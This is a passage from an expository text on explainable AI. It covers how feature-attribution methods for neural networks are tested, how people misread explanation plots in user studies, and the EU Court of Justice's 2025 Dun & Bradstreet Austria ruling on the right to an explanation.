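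A network needs a value for every input, so deleting a feature means replacing its value. *An Input Variable Importance Definition based on Empirical Data Probability Distribution* replaces a feature's value with values it takes elsewhere in the training data, and averages the change in output over all cases and replacements. This requires no class labels, unlike the method of Kemp and colleagues, who measured the loss of predictive ability. The two measures can give different results for an overfitted network.

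The result also depends on the replacement. Take the nine cases that combine x1 = −5, 0 and 5 with x2 = −3, 0 and 3 in the example network. The table shows the average size of the change in log-odds:

| Replacement | Replacing x1 | Replacing x2 |
|---|---|---|
| The mean of each feature (0 and 0) | 2.51 | 0.69 |
| x1 = 5 or x2 = −3 | 1.25 | 1.29 |
| Every value in the data in turn | 1.67 | 0.92 |

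All three rows show that the connection-weight scores of 0 and 12 are wrong for this network, but the rows give different rankings. With the means, x1 matters more than three times as much as x2, while with the values in the second row, x2 matters slightly more. The Garson scores of 67% and 33% are close to the proportions in the last row only by coincidence, because the Garson calculation doesn't use the biases.

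A deletion test has a baseline, as Shapley values do, and tends to favour methods that share it. If the test replaces features with their means, an attribution calculated relative to the means has an advantage over one calculated relative to another input, even if both are correct by their own definitions. Deletion also produces unrealistic inputs when features are correlated, so a large drop in accuracy may show only that the network handles such inputs badly.

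### Retraining after deletion

In 2018, Sara Hooker and co-workers proposed a way to avoid that problem for image classifiers. They used an attribution method to find the most important pixels of every image, replaced a fixed share of them with the average colour, and trained a new network on the altered images. The altered images therefore resemble the new network's training data. If its accuracy is much lower than the original network's, the deleted pixels carried information that the remaining pixels did not.

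Several popular methods, including the gradient and integrated gradients, did no better than choosing pixels at random. Some methods that average the squared gradient over many noisy copies of an image did much better. Deleting pixels at random did surprisingly little damage. With 90% of the pixels removed this way, networks could still classify well over half of the ImageNet test photographs correctly.

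Retraining a network after deleting a feature tests whether the remaining features can replace it, rather than how much the original network used it. Suppose x1 and x2 are identical in every case and the network uses only x1. An attribution that gives all the credit to x1 is correct. But when x1 is deleted, the retrained network learns to use x2 and performs just as well, so the correct attribution fails the test. The classical stepwise method may have done poorly in the trout study for the same reason, since habitat features often overlap.

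Retraining can also reward a useless attribution. When a method chooses different features for different cases, the pattern of deletions can reveal the class. For example, a method might always rank x1 first for cases in the class and x2 first for all others. If the analyst replaces each case's top feature with its mean, the new network can classify every case by which feature is at its mean. Its accuracy doesn't fall, however much information the deleted values carried, so the test result reflects the pattern of deletions instead of the importance of the deleted features. Yao Rong and co-workers showed in 2022 that this kind of leak affects the results for images.

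A single ranking for the whole dataset avoids the leak, because the analyst deletes the same columns from every case. The 2026 EEG study used this form of the test to check its gate. Watts and Worner's comparison of chosen and random climate features was a retraining test in reverse, since they kept the highest-ranked features and deleted the rest.

### Randomising the weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if that learning is erased. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and co-workers used this idea to test explanations of image classifiers. They replaced the weights in the last layer of a trained network with random numbers and recomputed the explanation for the same image. Then they randomised the layer before it, and so on down to the first layer. They compared the new explanations with the original by eye and by several measures of similarity.

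The gradient changed, as it should. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, hardly changed when the upper layers were random. Its pictures had looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, which a method can do using little of what the network has learned about classes. In a second test, Adebayo and co-workers trained networks on shuffled labels and checked whether the explanations differed from those of networks trained on the correct labels. Olden and Jackson's randomisation test uses the same shuffling.

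The weight test is easy to apply to the older scores. Suppose the output weights of the example network change from 6 and −6 to 1 and 4. The function is now quite different, since increasing x1 always raises the output. The connection-weight scores change from 0 and 12 to 10 and −3, but the Garson scores stay at 67% and 33% in the version where the output weights cancel. This version fails by Adebayo's standard, as it would for any network with one hidden layer and non-zero output weights.

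Passing the test is weak evidence that a measure works. The connection-weight score passes even though it misses the influence of x1 entirely, and any arbitrary formula that used all the weights would pass too. Failing is stronger evidence that a measure is flawed, but it isn't decisive. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the failures in the original experiments may reflect the images and tasks more than the methods. If a picture contains only a digit on a black background, an explanation of almost any network will tend to highlight the digit.

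### Benchmarks with built-in answers

Another approach is to test the measures on a model simple enough for its behaviour to be beyond dispute. OpenXAI, a benchmark for tabular data that Chirag Agarwal and co-workers released in 2022, includes logistic regressions and treats their coefficients as the correct explanation. The gradient of the log-odds equals the coefficient, so it gets a perfect score by definition. A Shapley value multiplies the coefficient by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline, so it can score lower even when it is correct.

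XAI-Units, a benchmark from 2025, extends the idea to networks. It pairs datasets with models whose internal mechanism is known. Each model is built to show one kind of behaviour, such as an interaction between features or effects that cancel. Knowing the mechanism removes the doubt about whether the network learned what the researcher intended, but researchers still have to decide what scores a good method should give.

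The example network shows how hard that decision can be. When x2 is −3, the output does not depend on x1, so a reasonable test might require a score of zero for x1 in the case (0, −3). The gradient passes this test because it is zero for x1 there. With (5, −2) as the baseline, the Shapley values are +1.39 for x1 and −1.39 for x2. They cancel because the case and the baseline have practically the same output, and the value for x1 is not zero because the Shapley calculation includes the effect of changing x1 while x2 is still −2. The test would count this as a mistake, although the arithmetic is correct and a user comparing the case with the baseline might want to know that two effects had offset each other.

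Selbæk and Hammer's 2026 comparison doesn't require known answers, because it scores effect curves against the model's own predictions. But the score is biased because it adds up one curve per feature and so counts every interaction as a loss, even if each curve is exactly what its definition requires.

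## Presenting influence to people

The tests in the previous section check whether a measure correctly describes the network or the data behind it. But most users see the measure as a picture, and even a correct number can mislead them if they mistake it for a measure of something else. Pictures also omit information, and what they omit depends on the kind of picture.

### What each display shows and omits

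| Display | What a reader can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network drawing | Which features feed which hidden units, with the size and sign of each weight | The biases, the range of the data and the size of any effect on the output |
| Effect curve | The shape and direction of one feature's effect | Interactions, if there is only one curve |
| Ranked bars | The order of the features over a whole dataset | Direction, shape and interactions |
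| Nomogram | The exact prediction for any case of an additive model | How certain each effect is |
| Signed bars for one case | Which features raised or lowered this prediction, compared with a baseline | The effect of changing a feature, and often the baseline itself |
| SHAP summary plot | How one feature's attributions vary over many cases | Which other features cause the variation |
| Heat map on an image | Where the influential pixels are | What it is about those pixels that matters |

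Tzeng and Ma (2005), in *Opening the Black Box*, point out that a small weight in the next layer can cancel a large one, so a reader can easily mistake a thick line in a network drawing for a strong influence. In their drawings of a network that classifies points in an MRI scan of a head, the width of a line depends on the product of the two weights on its path. They also sized each hidden unit by its share of the hidden layer's total output. When they removed four unimportant-looking units from a trained network, classification took 15% less computation and the result changed by only about 0.5%. Using a drawing to simplify a network is less ambitious than using it to explain one, but the user can check the result.

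Effect curves and ranked bars can mislead readers about a particular place or person. In *Explainable artificial intelligence enhances the ecological interpretability*, Ryo, Angelov and colleagues (2021) applied several displays to one random forest, which predicts from climate data where African elephants can live. Rainfall in the wettest quarter of the year ranked first for the whole region, and its effect curve rose and then levelled off. The curve shows only an association in the model, so it does not establish that more rain would bring elephants to a particular dry site. When Ryo and colleagues drew signed bars with LIME for three randomly chosen sites, rainfall in the wettest quarter was not among the top five features at any of them. They suggest that it explains differences across the region while other conditions matter more locally. However, they plotted only five features, so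 it could have ranked sixth, and LIME's simple model did not reproduce the forest perfectly.

Ranked bars often run from 0 to 100, and readers may take 0 to mean no influence. In *Identification of risk factors for mortality associated with COVID-19*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) pooled and scaled to this range the weights of a network that used nine features to predict which of 246 hospital patients would die. Some software stretches the scores so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 100. The example network's Garson scores of 33% and 67% would then become 0 and 100, and x2 would score 0 even though it can move the probability from 0.05 to 0.95.

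Bars of this kind don't show whether a high value is good or bad for the patient, so Yu and colleagues added LIME plots for four patients. For one survivor, a platelet count above 237 was among the features that supported survival. They write in the text that the plots explain the nine-feature network, but in the caption they name a second network with 32 features, so it's unclear which model the plots describe.

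A nomogram has one ruler for each feature. The user reads the points for a patient's value on each ruler, adds them up, and finds the matching probability on a final scale. This works only if the log-odds are a sum of separate effects, so an ordinary nomogram can't represent the example network. It would suit Yu and colleagues' logistic regression, in which each year of age multiplies the odds of death by 1.09 and each unit of urea nitrogen multiplies them by 1.08.

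Suppose the ruler for age runs from 40 to 80 years and the one for urea nitrogen from 0 to 20 units. They cover 40 × ln(1.09) = 3.45 and 20 × ln(1.08) = 1.54 on the log-odds scale, or 100 and 45 points. A ruler's length depends partly on the range chosen for the feature, so a longer ruler doesn't necessarily mean a more important feature. Extending the urea ruler to 40 units to fit one unusual patient would lengthen it to 89 points without changing the model. The effect of urea nitrogen was also not statistically significant, which the ruler doesn't show.

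A common mistake with signed bars is to read log-odds as probabilities. In the earlier Shapley example, x2 received +1.33, a change in log-odds that would raise a probability of 5% to only 17%. Readers may also mistake a bar for a causal effect. With the pneumonia data, a patient could have concluded from her asthma bar that asthma had protected her.

A SHAP summary plot has one row for each feature and one dot for each case. The dot's horizontal position is the feature's Shapley value for that case, and its colour shows whether the feature's own value is low or high. For the example network, we can plot the nine cases that combine x1 = −5, 0 and 5 with x2 = −3, 0 and 3, using the same nine as the baseline. In the row for x1, the three cases with x1 = 0 are on the right, at 1.25, 3.06 and 3.21. The six cases with low or high x1 are on the left, between −1.60 and −0.63. The plot therefore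 shows the hump, which ranked bars would not show.

However, the dot at 1.25 belongs to the case (0, −3), whose output is the same for every value of x1. A reader would probably think that x1 had raised this patient's risk and that a different x1 would have lowered it. As in the earlier benchmark example, the 1.25 comes from changing x1 at other values of x2.

Heat maps on images also leave out information. If a bright patch on an X-ray covers both the edge of a lung and a hospital's watermark, a radiologist can't tell from the map which of them influenced the network. Software may also scale the colours separately for each image, so the brightest patch looks equally bright whether its influence is large or tiny.

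### How data scientists read the plots

Professionals may make these mistakes too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use one of two tools. Six saw the curves and bars of a GAM, and five saw SHAP plots for a boosted-tree model. Both models used data from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

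The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise and asked a question about each:

| Problem | Found by, of 11 |
|---|---|
| The average age, 38, in place of the true age for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Three different names for the same type of employer | 1 |
| The same information about education in two features | 3 |
| Arbitrary ranges for weekly working hours | 3 |
| A model from 1994 for present-day incomes | 10 |
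| Too few misclassified cases (20) to show how to improve the model | 8 |

A participant got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or for asking for more tests. The high score for the 1994 problem is weak evidence that the plots helped, because the researchers asked directly whether the model would still work on current data. On the four problems that concerned individual features, participants earned credit in 11 of 44 cases. They still rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

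The false ages produced a spike at 38 that was easy to see in the plots. One participant noticed it and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The plot showed an odd feature of the model, as a good effect curve should, but the participant accepted it as a fact about income.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and models. They asked the participants to describe what the axes of each plot represented. The answers for the axis with the scores were as follows:

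| Description of the score axis | Bars for one case | Curve for one feature | Ranking of all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48% |

Many of the people in the last row thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true classes. The test is strict, since someone may use a plot sensibly without being able to define its units, but a person who thinks a SHAP value is a prediction will misread almost every bar.

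For about half of the participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared as the most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to express suspicion, and they rated the model just as ready for use. Across all the groups, about two thirds gave ratings above the neutral point.

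Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists over-trust these tools. But every participant in the survey saw plots, so it can't show how ready they would have judged the model to be from its accuracy alone. Some said they relied on the performance figures and their experience.

Participants who saw the GAM read the plots more accurately than those who saw SHAP, and reported less mental effort. This favours the GAM display, though the two groups were looking at different models. People with more experience of machine learning were less confident that the model was reasonable. The correlation was −0.27, which accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the ratings, although Kaur and colleagues call it strong.

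### Seeing the model and catching its mistakes

SHAP values are hard to understand, so these results might apply more to SHAP and similar scores than to explanations in general. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested a case in which the explanation was simple, complete and exactly right. Across four experiments, they asked 3,800 people online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Some participants saw its coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either eight features or just two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The researchers built the two versions to give the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments.

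The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Each participant practiced on ten apartments and then saw twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price. Another group estimated the prices without a model.

Participants who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed its predictions no more closely than participants who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs. Following the model more closely would have helped, because its predictions were better on average than the participants' adjusted ones.

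The last two apartments were unusual. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. Participants who could see this coefficient corrected the price less than those who could not. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, participants who saw the coefficients made worse estimates than those who saw a black box, and participants without a model made the best estimates.

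The second experiment, with 750 new participants, used prices divided by ten to bring them closer to typical American ones. The results were much the same. In both experiments, people shown the eight-feature model with visible coefficients, which gave them the most to read, made the worst guesses about the model and the worst price estimates.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they knew that there would be a model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

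weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. People gave the simple visible model no more weight than the eight-feature black box. This time, seeing the coefficients did not make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes, perhaps because they had already noticed the odd apartments while making their own estimates.

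The fourth experiment tested this idea on 800 people. Half of them saw a message in red when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less than people who saw a black box. With the message, the two groups did not differ significantly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues infer that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. This is plausible, but the message also asked people to take the unusual combination into account, so it could have improved their estimates even if the numbers had not distracted them.

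All the participants were laypeople paid a flat fee, and they worked with one linear model of prices. An experienced valuer might use the same coefficients better. Still, a bad explanation is unlikely to have caused the results, because the coefficients describe a linear model completely.

### Four outcomes that can move separately

The apartment experiments also show why a claim that an explanation "works" needs to say what improved.

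| Outcome | Measure in the apartment experiments | Effect of showing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Much smaller for the two-feature model |
| Trust | Stated confidence in the model's prediction | Slightly higher for the two-feature model in the first experiment, but not in the second |
| Correct reliance | Following good predictions and correcting bad ones | No closer following, and less correction in three of the four experiments |
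| Quality of the decision | Error in the final price estimate | No improvement, and larger errors for an unusual apartment |

In the first experiment, people rated their confidence in the simple visible model 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than their confidence in the eight-feature black box. But their own estimates were equally close to both models' predictions. Asking people whether they trust a model is therefore a poor substitute for observing how they use it.

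Correct reliance is harder to measure than trust. If a person and a model agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), an experiment with an assistant that explains a model in conversation, therefore looks separately at cases in which the user's first answer differs from the model's advice. It uses two ratios from earlier work:

reliance on the AI = times the user switches to the AI's correct answer / times the user is wrong at first and the AI is right

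self-reliance = times the user keeps a correct answer / times the user is right at first and the AI is wrong

Suppose a doctor and a model each make 100 yes/no decisions. They are both right in 50 cases and both wrong in 10. In 30 cases only the model is right, and in the other 10 only the doctor is. The doctor may respond to the model's advice in various ways:

| Response to an explanation | Reliance on the AI | Self-reliance | Correct final decisions |
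|---|---|---|---|
| Switches in half of all disagreements | 50% | 50% | 70 |
| Switches in 80% of all disagreements | 80% | 20% | 76 |
| Switches in 80% of cases where the model is right and 20% where it is wrong | 80% | 80% | 82 |

In the second row, the only effect of the explanation is that the doctor defers to the model more often. Her decisions still improve, because the model is usually right when they disagree. If the doctor were better than the model, with 30 cases in which only she was right and 10 in which only the model was, the same increase in deference would reduce her correct decisions from 70 to 64. The third row is the only one in which the doctor can tell good advice from bad, and the only one in which the pair makes more correct decisions than the 80 the model makes alone.

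### Where the evidence stood in 2025 and 2026

Much of the newer evidence concerns what people say about a system. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, selected 90 of 1,305 studies. Sixty measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires, and the other 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. A correlation between explainability and trust in such data can't show whether people trusted the right predictions.

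The imbalance also appears in medicine, where correct reliance is important. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 works that measured trust, 23 that measured how well people did the task, and only 2 that measured reliance. It defines reliance as a willingness to hand control to the machine, so a user could show reliance by following the machine even when it is wrong.

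*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added text written by a large language model to the usual visualisations. Users said they understood the AI's decisions better and trusted the AI more. When users' ratings of their own understanding rose by a point, their trust tended to rise by about 0.68 points. An explanation could produce both increases by being pleasant to read. The data scientists who rated their confidence at 5.6 out of 7 missed most of the planted faults, which is a good reason to measure actual understanding as well.

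The benefit of attributions is less clear where researchers have measured performance. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews a study in which people working with a model did better than the model alone, but explanations of single predictions added no significant improvement over showing the model's probability. A second experiment found no significant effect on trust either. The review also describes an experiment with 60 people in which meaningless explanations made it harder to judge how well the system performed.

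People may not notice when an explanation fails to help them. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites research in which users preferred and trusted one decision aid even though they performed worse with it than with another. It also cites evidence that explanations can improve joint performance in some settings while encouraging uncritical agreement. These findings support the main conclusion of the apartment experiments, that more understanding or trust need not lead to better decisions. They don't show that explanations never help, and a 2024 survey found inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance.

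### Informing or persuading

The strongest evidence for showing people how a model works comes from those who were looking for faults. In the pneumonia project, a readable rule exposed the dangerous pattern for asthma. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read their model's coefficients, saw that it overvalued bathrooms, and designed test apartments that would make it fail. They say that this would have been harder with a black box. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, one participant who saw the spike at 38 asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?"

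The same spike seemed reasonable to others, and some participants invented plausible explanations for plots with the wrong feature names. One such explanation attributed a high income to a college education, full-time private-sector work and marriage. People know enough about incomes, houses or illnesses to find a reason for almost any ranking. Readers therefore accept an attribution most easily when it agrees with what they already believe, but this agreement is weak evidence that the model is right.

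These findings are consistent if the benefit depends on the reader's task. A developer can look for suspicious jumps in the effect curve for age, then check the original data. A doctor who sees a list of bars beside every prediction has no such specific question and little time, and the bars may draw attention away from the patient. For everyday decisions, it seems better to show the prediction with a warning about unusual inputs and provide the attribution only on request. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest both changes, and also suggest that users make their own estimate before they see the model's. Their fourth experiment directly supports the warning. The support for making an estimate first is less direct, because the third experiment also differed from the others in the amount of practice.

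Designers can prevent some misreadings without changing the method. They can label the axis of a bar chart "change in log-odds compared with the average patient" instead of "SHAP value", use the same scale for every patient, and mark where the data are on an effect curve. Finding out whether such changes lead to better decisions requires testing with users.

### What people must learn about a decision

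A person subject to an automated decision wants an explanation so she can know whether the model used the right facts about her and whether she has grounds to object, while someone using the model wants one to help decide whether to follow it.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice, 2025, case C-203/22) concerns a woman known as CK. An Austrian mobile operator refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. Equal weights alone don't reveal a feature's influence, as the earlier examples with different units and scales show, and CK could not work out from this how her score had come about.

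There were also signs that the information was false. The score the company disclosed to CK showed very good credit, but the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. An expert for the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the disclosure.

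The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that this is a right to an explanation. The company must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result, so that the person can express her view and contest the decision. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough by itself.

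The ruling doesn't prescribe SHAP or any other method. But the words "actually applied" could be a problem for a company that plans to rely on a simple model fitted around the case, because that model may not match the real one. A list of signed bars without a baseline also wouldn't show the person what her result had been compared with.

The Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says it "could in particular be appropriate" to explain to the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This wording makes such an explanation an option rather than a general duty, and the press release does not bind the Court.

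An attribution doesn't provide that information. Suppose a lender uses the example network and accepts applicants with a probability of at least 0.5. An applicant with x1 = 2 and x2 = 0 gets a probability of 0.20 and is refused. She would have been accepted with an x1 of 1.49 and the same x2, or with an x2 of 1.01 and the same x1. The lender can find both values by drawing an effect curve for each feature through her case. Her Shapley values, with (0, 0) as the baseline, are −3.82 for x1 and 0 for x2, so someone looking only at the bars could conclude that x2 doesn't matter.

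This answer describes only how the model would have responded to different data, so it doesn't show that changing her circumstances would make her more likely to repay. One of the features might be her age, which she can't change. With more features, many combinations of changes would reverse the decision, so the lender can choose which ones to mention.

If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the Court of Justice requires it to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about how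 the ruling affects credit scoring.
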